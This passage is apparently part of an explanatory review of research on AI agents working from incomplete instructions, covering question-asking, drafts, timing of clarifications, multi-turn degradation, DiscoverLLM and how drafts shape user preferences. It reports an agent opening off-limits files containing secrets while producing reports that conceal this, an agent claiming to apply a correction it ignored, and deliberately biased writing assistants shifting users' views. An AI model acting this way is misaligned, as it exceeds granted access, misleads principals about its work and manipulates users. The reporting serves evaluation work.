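An agent can ask only about gaps it notices, but a draft gives the principal a chance to notice gaps the agent missed, as with the eight-digit figures in the quarterly report. This is an inference from the results above, because none of these studies gave some principals questions and others drafts on the same tasks.

A draft of the finished product can fail to reveal that a constraint was missing from the instructions. In one *AM-Bench* task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report from a website's access logs 12 times, half with full instructions and half with ambiguous constraints. In five of the 12 runs it opened material that the full instructions put off limits, and in at least two of those the material included secrets. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, so a reader could not have told from a report whether the agent had opened that material.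 The agent did not ask a question in any of the runs.

A plan might have exposed the problem. If the agent working for the sales manager lists "check the totals against individual customer records" as a step, the manager can remove it. But the agent has to include the step, and in the meeting task, an agent that wrote its plan before looking through its tools would not have known that the validation packet existed. The manager also has to recognise the danger, and "consult the validation packet" sounds harmless. Some principals may approve a plan without reading it closely. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests, and that the company introduced a more automatic mode partly because people tire of approving them.

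A test run on one sales region, with a record of every file the agent opened, would show what the agent did as well as what it intended to do. But the agent would already have opened the customer records by then. That is acceptable if the records are dummy copies, but if the forbidden step is deleting a live database, the test would reveal the mistake too late to prevent it.

For constraints like these, the principal or the developer can have the system enforce the limit, which is more reliable than waiting for a question or a draft. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system block dangerous actions or require outside confirmation, whatever the agent intends. If the manager withholds access to the customer records, the agent can't open them by mistake. If the agent needs them, it will run into the block and have a specific question to ask.

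## When a missing requirement arrives: an experiment on timing

An agent may be halfway through a quarterly report before it finds that the customer records are locked and asks about them. By then it has chosen its tables and written several pages, so the answer may help less than it would have at the start. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how quickly answers lose value as a task progresses.

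The experiment used 84 tasks with missing information from the LHAW collection. Agents attempted each task with full instructions, without the missing information, and with the information supplied after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the work. To time these messages, the researchers first counted how many actions each model needed with full instructions. Each message read as if the user had just remembered something, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Agents could not ask questions, so the timing did not depend on whether they noticed the gap. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per task, there were 6,048 runs.

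The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short jobs with online tools and databases, TheAgentCompany has office work at a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software. The missing item was usually the goal, an input (which data to use or where to find it) or a constraint (a rule the result must obey). A few tasks lacked background knowledge, but too few to say much about timing.

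### Why a late answer may be worth less

Gulati and colleagues explain the expected loss with a simple model of commitment. VOI(*t*) is the value of receiving the missing item at time *t*, measured here as the gain in the success rate. C(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that item. The model assumes that agents can't undo those actions, which limits what a late answer can add:

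VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

Suppose that knowing the goal from the start would raise the success rate by 40 points. If three quarters of the agent's actions so far depended on the goal, learning it now can add at most 10 points.

A goal affects almost every step, so the model predicts that the value of learning it falls early. An input affects only the steps that use the data, and an agent may find the right source by looking around, so the value of learning it should fall gradually. An agent can break a constraint without noticing, and having to repair the damage may offset some of the benefit of learning about the constraint.

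The researchers never measured C, so their results can't confirm the formula directly. Its main assumption also fits actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, much better than those that can, such as writing a paragraph. And because C is a share of the actions so far, it doesn't account for how many there have been. If an agent's first action depended on the goal, C is already 1, and the formula gives the goal no value from then on.

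### Goals, inputs and constraints

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged over pairs of one task and one model.

| Missing information | Full instructions | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
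| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at 10 percent was almost as good as having it from the start. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and agents without guidance produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned at 10 percent that the user wanted CSV, they produced it straight away. At 50 percent, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90 percent all three had finished in the wrong format.

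The goal figures come from only 18 pairs. They correspond to 14 successes at 10 percent, then 9, 8, 7 and 7 at the later points, so after the first drop, each step changes the count by at most one pair. MCP-Atlas tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent mark came after the first or second action. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent on a 400-action project has 40 actions to learn the goal or only two.

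Goal information kept about a quarter of its benefit when it arrived 30 percent of the way through the work. Success was 0.50, compared with 0.40 without the goal. In a significance test in the appendix, goal information also still helped at 30 percent on tasks where its absence usually causes failure. These results don't fully support the abstract, which describes goal information as losing nearly all its value after 10 percent of the work, with success dropping to the level of never receiving it.

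The abstract's claim that input information keeps its value until roughly halfway has even weaker support. On MCP-Atlas, full instructions raised success by 0.24, but supplying the input 30 or 50 percent of the way through raised it by only 0.03. For both goals and inputs, supplying the information at 30 percent gave only about a quarter of the benefit of supplying it at 10 percent, and the input curve looks flatter mainly because it starts lower.

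According to the abstract, any information supplied after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never receiving it. But on SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with late information of every type than without it, even when constraints arrived at 90 percent (0.68 against 0.56). The clearest sign of harm came from MCP-Atlas inputs supplied at 90 percent, where the success rate was 0.25, compared with 0.33 when the inputs were never supplied. That difference is about two pairs out of 28 and could easily be chance.

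The SWE-Bench Pro results also fit the commitment model poorly. Supplying the goal at 90 percent still gave agents 0.25 of a possible 0.37. By the formula, no more than a third of their actions up to then could have depended on the goal, which is hard to believe because the goal determines what they are building. They probably revised their earlier code, which the formula assumes they can't do. Goals also kept more of their early benefit than inputs did, the reverse of the prediction. Some repairs took a single action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which makes the curves look flatter than they should. Even so, how easily an agent can undo its work may matter as much as the kind of information missing.

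The effect of timing is harder to judge for constraints. On MCP-Atlas, agents did equally badly with and without them, so there was no benefit to lose by supplying them late, and on TheAgentCompany no agent succeeded at any of the constraint tasks. One of those tasks asked for a budget report but didn't say that the figures should be in thousands, much like the requirement the sales manager forgot to mention. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale their finished tables and sometimes introduced rounding errors. After a late change like this, the principal has a reason to recheck figures that were right before.

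### When agents chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could question a simulated user. In the prompt, the researchers warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
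| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The sessions don't show that waiting until the middle of a task to ask what to deliver did any harm, though it puts a lot of work at risk. The recommendation to ask about goals in the first tenth of a task comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded on 8% to 12% of tasks regardless of when they received the goal, no better than when they never received it. Even with full instructions, they succeeded on only 20% of those tasks, so most failures had other causes. The three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask earlier.

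The researchers argue that timing effects depend mainly on the task, because different models' success rates followed similar patterns across tasks. The patterns were most similar on TheAgentCompany, where timing made little difference, so the similarity may only show that the same tasks were hard for different models.

A larger test suggests that the effect of timing depends on the model. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave web agents 165 tasks with an incomplete or mistaken request and sent the necessary update partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47 percent of tasks when the update came after a fifth of the work and 57 percent when it came after four fifths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47 percent to 42. Without the update, both succeeded in about 14 percent. Zou and colleagues suggest that stronger models can keep the useful part of their earlier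 work and repair the rest. They report a much steeper decline for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, from 44 percent to 24, but most of the Haiku figures are identical to those printed for DeepSeek V3.1, so at least one set must be wrong.

One failure shows why repairs are difficult. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user told it to start from a different place. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the route planner, then reported times for the wrong journey. A reply such as "Understood, I'll start from there" is therefore weak evidence that an agent has applied a correction.

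### Drafts of the outcome first, questions about data later

For the quarterly report, these results suggest settling the outcome before the agent does much work. The agent should show the manager the outlines that treat the lost customer differently before it makes tables and charts, because the manager's choice affects which tables the report needs. It should also find out in the first few minutes whether the manager wants a slide deck instead of a document.

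Questions about data can often wait a little, more because of what the agent learns as it works than because of the curves. Before opening the folder, it doesn't know that the two spreadsheets disagree about September. After a few minutes, it can tell whether they differ in a column the report uses, and it may find out from a note which one is right. It should still ask before building much on either file. Limits on what the agent may open or change need to be in place before it starts.

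This advice is an inference, because Gulati and colleagues tested supplied answers, not drafts. Their messages always contained the missing information, while a manager looking at a draft may overlook the problem or misread its cause. Drafts also take time. If an agent spends the first 30 percent of a job polishing a sample, the manager's reaction comes when goal information on MCP-Atlas had already lost most of its value. A rough outline could get a reaction much sooner. However, an agent that expects to discard its draft may change direction more easily than one already building the final product.

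### Requirements that arrive piece by piece

Drafts may bring out requirements one at a time, and language models can handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. One instruction was a math problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. A simulated user began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then revealed over several messages how many he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

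Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising, scores averaged 39 percent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Models that received all the pieces in one message scored 95 percent as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Scores fell even when the instruction was split over only two messages. The 2026 conference version of the paper adds that the piecemeal conversations had a scoring advantage, since each was scored on its best answer, while the single-message conversations allowed only one try.

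The models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept those answers even when new details contradicted them. Their best attempts were only about 16 percent worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. A principal who corrects a draft three times may therefore get an excellent result or a very poor one from the same model.

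The drop is smaller in newer models. The team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop had shrunk to 33 percent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested later models on the same kinds of task and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. These tests only add information, but a principal may also reverse a decision. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared clarifications, rejections and revisions with equivalent single messages and found losses that could persist or grow over longer dialogues.

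On larger software projects, giving requirements gradually can help. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models on 61 tasks that involved adding features to existing programs. All 12 did better when the requirements came in stages than all at once.

| Tasks completed | All requirements at the start | Requirements in stages | Stages plus reports of failures |
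|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Average of 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

The comparison favours giving requirements in stages, because the agent got another full working session with each new request but only one session when it had all the requirements at the start. An agent given the complete specification and several sessions to work on it might have done equally well. The staged requests also came in a sensible order and built on earlier ones.

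That order probably explains much of the difference from Laban and colleagues' results. In their tasks, a new detail could change the whole answer. When they tested two models on translation, where each message only added two more sentences to translate, the models performed no worse. If a manager sees a draft and asks for the report to be organised by product line instead of region, the agent has to change the whole report, and is more likely to leave parts of the old version in place than if the manager had asked for another section.

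Working in stages also had drawbacks. Feng and colleagues found that 11.4 percent of requirements that had been working failed at a later check. When an agent's first response to a request left something broken, only 15.4 percent of cases were fully working after two rounds of corrections. A principal who checks only the latest change will miss some of these failures.

### Restarting from one specification

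Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it and taking the result to a new conversation. Their experiments suggest that the new conversation matters as much as the summary. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received complete instructions and 59.1 when it received them in pieces. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the same conversation raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. Giving the model the same pieces in one message in a new conversation raised it to 90.9. The researchers wrote that message and left nothing out, whereas a summary by a model that is already making mistakes might omit a requirement, so the principal should read it before the agent starts again.

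Discarding everything the agent has written can also do harm. Li, Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51 percent of the failures but caused 15 percent of the successes to fail. It helped most when the model had to choose the right commands for a tool. On programming tasks it lowered scores by 13 points, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code.

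An agent could therefore restart from a new specification and keep only the work that still fits. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent that works similarly. When a message substantially changes the objective, the deliverables or the conditions for accepting them, the system opens a new "task contract" and carries forward the files and findings that remain valid. It answers questions about progress briefly while continuing the work. The paper does not compare this system with an agent that simply adds each message to the conversation.

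Developers have also tried to fix the problem in the models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, and argues that larger models won't be enough. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75 to 100 percent of the lost performance on arithmetic problems, though the smallest model got worse at answering complete instructions.

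Restarting the quarterly report need not take much of the manager's time. After the manager chooses an outline and marks up the sample page, the agent can write a half-page specification of the agreed structure, tone, units and data source, along with anything the manager has ruled out. It can then write the full report from that specification, reusing the tables that still apply. If the manager later wants the report to open with the lost customer, the agent should change the specification first, then check every section against it.

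## Helping people who do not yet know what they want: DiscoverLLM

A specification can record only what the manager has decided, and the manager may not yet have decided how to present the lost customer to the board. Most simulated users in the experiments on asking and timing knew all their requirements from the start.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models to help people work out what they want, using a simulated user who starts with only a vague idea. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal and feels wrong, so the person suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind, and the person doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The person realises only several turns later that the essay should reveal something personal in a restrained way. Kim and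 colleagues call each requirement an *intent*, and the process of forming it *intent discovery*.

### CollabLLM and the user with a hidden goal

Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding individual replies that people rate highly. This favours complete answers over questions, because a question alone gives the user nothing. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply according to how the rest of the conversation went. A language model played a user with a hidden goal, such as getting the assistant to reproduce an existing article. For each possible reply, the researchers simulated the next few turns several times and scored each conversation on the quality of the final work and how engaging the assistant was, with a deduction for length. The reply's reward was the average score, so a question could earn a high reward if the user's answer led to a better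 article.

One simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking, the untrained model wrote a function that put everything in lower case and removed common words. The trained model first asked about the choices the user had left open, and its function passed every test.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and people took 10.4 percent less time than with the untrained model. Some complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat themselves.

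Wu and colleagues' simulated user knows the goal from the start, so a good question always has an answer. Kim and colleagues also use a simulated user as a training signal, but theirs may not have an answer to a good question.

### A simulated user who can't say everything

Kim and colleagues begin with a finished work, such as a short story, and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the specific requirements it meets. The model then makes each requirement more general in steps, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet", and arranges the requirements in trees with the most general at the top. A typical work has about 27 requirements in five or six trees, which cover aspects such as subject, tone and structure.

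At the start, the simulated user has discovered only some of the intents at the top. It can discover a more specific intent only after the one above it. If *I_t* is the set of intents discovered by turn *t*, and *R*(*I_t*) is the set of undiscovered intents directly below them, then

*I*_(*t*+1) = *I_t* ∪ {the intents in *R*(*I_t*) that the assistant's reply brings out}

The simulated user can state a discovered intent plainly. The user can hint at an "emerging" intent but not name it. If all the unmet intents are still undiscovered, the user can say only that some aspect feels wrong.

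A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each reply and decides what it has brought out. There are three ways to make progress:

- **A matching draft:** if a draft or sample satisfies an intent, the user discovers it.
- **A specific question:** if the assistant asks directly about an intent, the user discovers it. A generic question doesn't count.
- **Near misses:** each related but wrong option adds 0.25 to a score. If the score exceeds a hidden threshold, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered. Otherwise the threshold falls by that amount, so near misses add up over several turns.

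Each intent's threshold starts at a random value between 0 and 1, because some wishes are easier to recognise than others.

Suppose one tree runs from "animal" to "pet", "cat" and "tabby cat", and the threshold for "cat" is 0.8. The user asks for a poem about an animal. In the first turn, the assistant offers a poem about a dog and another about a fox. A dog is a pet, so the user discovers "pet". Both animals are near misses for "cat" and together add 0.5, so "cat" stays undiscovered but its threshold falls to 0.3. The user can now say only something like "maybe another type of pet?"

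What happens in the second turn depends on the assistant's reply:

| Assistant's second reply | Effect on the user | What the user can say next | Intents discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What type of pet?" | None | Only that the pet still feels wrong | 0 |
| Poems about a hamster and a parrot | Two near misses add 0.5, so "cat" starts to emerge | A hint, such as "something a bit more independent?" | 0 |
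| "Would you like a cat?" | Discovers "cat" | "Yes, a cat" | 1 |
| A poem about a tabby cat | Discovers "cat" and "tabby cat" | What else is wrong with the poem, if anything | 2 |

The last reply does best, but the assistant cannot know that the user will like tabby cats. Offering several different animals improves its chances, because one matching option is enough for the user to discover an intent.

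### From discoveries to a trained model

An assistant's reply earns one point for each newly discovered intent, minus a penalty for length:

reward = new intents − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

A reply of 750 tokens that brings out one intent therefore earns 0.5. The penalty reaches its maximum of one point at 1,250 tokens, so a reply ten times that length loses no more, although a person reading it would notice the difference. The penalty also had little effect in practice. When Kim and colleagues trained one model without it, conversations grew by only 2 percent and the model brought out slightly more intents.

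The training has up to four stages:

1. **Collecting conversations.** The researchers took 500 stories, 500 news articles and 500 drawings written as SVG code, and built a simulated user from each. At every turn, GPT-4o mini replied without special instructions and GPT-4.1 replied with instructions to explore possibilities together with the user. The reply with the higher reward continued the conversation, which lasted five turns.
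2. **Imitation.** In supervised fine-tuning, a smaller model learned to reproduce the winning replies.
3. **Comparison.** In direct preference optimisation, the model learned to make the winning reply at each turn more likely than the losing one.
4. **Practice.** The model wrote four replies of its own, received rewards for them from the simulator, and learned to favour the better ones. This method is called GRPO.

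Kim and colleagues applied the first three stages to Llama 3.1 8B and all four to Qwen3 8B. They also tried leaving out some stages. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may already be better at offering useful options.

### Gains from training

The main measure was the share of intents that the simulated users had discovered after five turns, excluding intents that either every model or no model brought out.

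| Discovery score | Stories | News articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama with a prompt | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM (based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, imitation and comparison | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with a prompt | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, all stages | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

The best trained version gained about 10 percent on average over the best alternative. Llama gained nothing on articles, while the other gains ranged from 4 percent for Qwen on drawings to 17 percent for Qwen on articles. These figures slightly overstate the gains because Kim and colleagues picked the best of several trained versions for each task. Qwen scored only 42.6 on drawings after training by imitation and comparison, worse than with no training.

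Articles may have been harder because they follow conventions. Kim and colleagues found that the trained model varied the structure of an article when the user needed the usual one. The training data had already suggested that exploring is less useful for articles, since GPT-4.1's exploratory replies won 73 percent of turns on stories but 54 percent on articles. A quarterly report is more like an article than a poem, so an agent should probably keep the format the board is used to and offer alternatives only for the parts that are still open, such as the lost customer.

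Discovering more intents didn't always lead to better work. GPT-5.1 judged how many of the most specific requirements the assistant's final version met in each conversation. Llama's stories met 30.0 percent before training and 28.4 percent after the imitation and comparison stages, even though users had discovered more intents. Qwen's stories improved from 30.8 percent with a prompt to 33.7 percent after all the training stages. On every task, even the best models met fewer than two in five of these requirements.

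To see what the models had learned, Kim and colleagues used a language model to sort Qwen's turns on stories into those that offered several options or questions and those that worked on a single version. In sequences of three turns, untrained Qwen worked on a single version in all three 91 percent of the time. After training by imitation alone, it offered options or questions in all three turns 43 percent of the time. The model with the highest discovery score had the most balanced mixture of offering options and refining one.

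Alternating helps because the user has to settle on one option before discovering the details below it. In one conversation, the user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the chief executive. Both the untrained and the trained model wrote a draft, and the user was vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology. The untrained model kept changing small details of the same story. The trained model offered three distinct versions, which helped the user realise that the story should have a cyberpunk setting and involve stolen technology. The model then combined those ideas in a single story.

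The training also carried over to other kinds of work, including travel plans, research abstracts and web page components. On 50 such tasks, Llama trained on stories by comparison alone scored 54.6, while the best alternative scored 48.8. But CollabLLM was slightly ahead on charts made with code.

### How people rated it

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people online to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. After at least eight turns, participants rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The share who rated it 8 or higher was 84 percent for the trained model, 80 percent for the untrained model and 72 percent for the untrained model with a prompt.

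These percentages would fit groups of 25 people. If so, the trained model satisfied one more person than the untrained model and three more than the prompted one. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. People who used the trained model also gave higher ratings early on and spent less time on the task. But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the times don't show how soon people would have stopped on their own.

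In their comments, some participants said the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that the model removed an idea completely when asked to adjust it. Participants also complained that the prompted model's options lacked variety, although one said these had "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own".

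The complaint about standardised options matters because near misses, like the parallel drafts in the design experiments, help only if they differ in a way the user cares about.

### Do open questions really fail?

The simulated results depend on a rule that Kim and colleagues chose. The simulated user can't learn what it wants by thinking about an open question such as "What type of pet?" An assistant that relies on such questions must therefore do badly. The results show which strategies work for people who can't answer open questions, but not how many people are like that.

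One prompt lowered Llama's score on drawings from 45.6 to 40.0. Kim and colleagues explain that Llama mostly responded to it by asking questions the simulated users couldn't answer. But the prompt's instructions were to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear, and its example was a generic request for more details, which could never bring out an intent under the simulator's rules. The prompt also recommended specific suggestions and multiple-choice answers, and Qwen did better because it offered concrete options.

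The fall in Llama's score is weak evidence that prompting doesn't work. GPT-4.1 had much better instructions when it produced the training conversations. They included the point that users often don't know what they want until they see options, and guidance on when to show several directions and when to build one. The baselines didn't include Llama or Qwen with those instructions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement required training.

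Kim and colleagues tested whether their results depended on other features of the simulator. They replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4 mini and with Claude Haiku 4.5, let the simulated user consider every tree at once, and tripled the effect of near misses. The trained Llama model stayed ahead by 2.8 to 4.4 points, so it probably had not just learned the quirks of one language model. However, none of the changes let the simulated user answer open questions.

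A better check used Wu and colleagues' simulator, where the simulated user has a complete goal and can answer questions about it. On 50 document-editing tasks, the DiscoverLLM model's final documents scored 0.274 for similarity to the target articles, compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM. On a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, DiscoverLLM and CollabLLM did about equally well. Learning to offer options apparently didn't make the model worse at helping users who already knew what they wanted.

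Research with real people gives some support for showing options. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people communicated their preferences more effectively through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to people struggling to put their preferences into words. That explanation fits requirements the manager recognises only on sight, such as a dislike of breezy prose, better than requirements the manager hasn't formed.

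People can also be wrong about what matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI to draft something, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems designed around their stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored those preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026), 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses and then rated responses. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

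These findings are a good reason not to ask the manager "How important is tone to you?" They apply less to a question such as "What does the board need to decide about the lost customer?", which concerns one real document and might prompt the manager to think the matter through.

Some participants in Wu and colleagues' study had that experience. One praised CollabLLM for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of". The comment suggests that questions can help people form requirements as well as state them. The participants in this study had already answered some brief questions about their topic, which may have given them a head start. Kim and colleagues gave their participants no such preparation.

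Kim and colleagues' user study compared whole assistants that mixed open questions, specific questions and drafts, so it can't show how often open questions fail. To find out, researchers would need to give the same task to people who don't yet know what they want, randomly assign each person one of these methods, and count the requirements each group develops.

### Revealing a preference or creating one

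In the simulator, "tabby cat" is in the tree before the conversation starts, so even a wonderful poem about a dog can't make the user want a dog instead. With a real person, the poem might do that, and the draft would then have created a new preference.

Psychologists have long doubted that people have a complete set of preferences before anyone asks. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, discusses *preference reversals*, in which equivalent ways of asking about the same options produce different rankings. For example, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask for more money to sell the second bet. If their preference were fixed, they should favor the same bet either way. Slovic describes the view that emerged from this research, that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them.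 Simon et al. (2008) add that people can change their preferences while making a decision.

An agent that shows drafts chooses what people see while they are forming a preference, and so can influence that preference. Ram and colleagues noted this side effect in their review of AI systems, and experiments on writing assistants suggest it can be substantial. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to favour one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted towards the model's side.

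A later study by some of the same researchers covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift also occurred among people who accepted no suggestions, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent it. About three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

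The researchers deliberately made these assistants one-sided, and opinions about public policy differ from wishes about a document. An ordinary draft may have less influence, or it may have more, because people probably care less about the structure of a report than about the death penalty. A draft may still affect what people want after they reject it. A manager who turns down two pages on the lost customer may still think the subject deserves one page, when a different first draft might have led to a single line.

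Kim and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that some users have no initial direction and form their intents entirely through the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Their simulated users partly resemble these users, because they can't ask for anything until the assistant brings it up. But in the simulation, the assistant can reveal only things the user is already inclined to want, and users never lose an intent once they have discovered it.

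To test this second assumption, Kim and colleagues looked for reversals in the 75 conversations with real people. A language model flagged possible cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed reversals in only 4 conversations, or 5.3 percent. In one, a person asked for fantasy and later wanted the story "grounded in reality", and in another, a person asked for free verse and then for rhyme. They also argue that allowing reversals would only make the task harder for every model.

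The check makes it unlikely that people were constantly changing their minds during these short writing tasks. With only 75 conversations, a true rate of reversals of up to about 13 percent is still plausible, and the researchers may have missed reversals that the language model didn't flag. Even so, it is reasonable to assume that most wishes in such conversations build on earlier ones.

It doesn't rule out that the drafts created those wishes. Someone who had no opinion, saw a cyberpunk story and asked for cyberpunk from then on would show no reversal. A strong early influence could even make reversals rarer, because the person would settle on the first attractive option. The participants also had little reason to reconsider, since they were writing on a topic from a list in sessions that averaged about 15 minutes. A manager might regret a choice the next morning, or when the board reacts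 to it.

A more informative experiment would randomize which draft people see first, such as a cyberpunk story or a historical one. If both groups ended up wanting the same kind of story, the drafts probably revealed an existing preference. If each group wanted more of the kind it saw first, the drafts helped create that preference. Satisfaction ratings can't distinguish these cases, because people might be satisfied with the result in either one.

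Creating a preference isn't necessarily bad. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct preferences, not just elicit them. If a draft leads the manager to decide that the board should hear about the lost customer in person, the draft's influence doesn't make the decision worse. The problem arises when the agent leaves out an option the manager would have preferred, or favours one for reasons the manager wouldn't endorse. DiscoverLLM's reward can't discourage this, because the simulated user's preferences never extend beyond its original tree.

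Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the studies of writing assistants, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. An agent could help the manager do the same by asking for a sentence or two about the lost customer before showing any drafts. The agent would get no credit for that open question in Kim and colleagues' simulator, but the manager could answer it in about a minute. Both could then compare the answer with what the manager prefers after seeing the drafts. If the manager has no answer, the agent can show versions that differ sharply, including at least one that departs from its own best guess.

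## Rough drafts, test runs and visible assumptions in long projects

The manager can compare three treatments of the lost customer in a few minutes. A project that takes an agent weeks involves many more such choices, most of which the principal can't foresee at the start. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how people write instructions for work of that length. They asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to imagine managing a team and briefing a new member. Each participant chose a complex project that would take a few months, such as a literature review, a gesture-controlled musical instrument or the renovation of a house. They then spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing them for an AI.

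The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. All 16 participants told the AI exactly what to produce, eight named the sources it should use, and at least seven set times or conditions for checking in. The participant with the house listed the city's building and planning departments, the history of the neighbourhood, and social media posts by people who had been through a renovation. He would have left all of this out of instructions for a human expert, because he would have hired someone who already knew where to look.

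Participants expected an AI to pick one reading of an unclear instruction and go ahead with it. One engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would work out that the project needed something simple. In *AM-Bench*, agents seldom asked about ambiguous instructions, which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

But mistrust explains only part of the extra length. Participants also wrote more for the AI because they thought it could read any amount of background, and they shortened the version for their colleague to spare that person's attention. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the study can't show whether the longer ones would have worked better. The participants were also experienced users of 2025 AI tools, and people with newer tools or less experience may write differently.

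One participant said that people often start a project without a clear idea of what they want. Participants wanted an AI that would help them work this out and would challenge weak assumptions before starting.

### Three proposals for a literature review

Petridis and colleagues propose three ways for an agent to do this. Their example is an AI that has to write a literature review on how managing AI agents compares with managing crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

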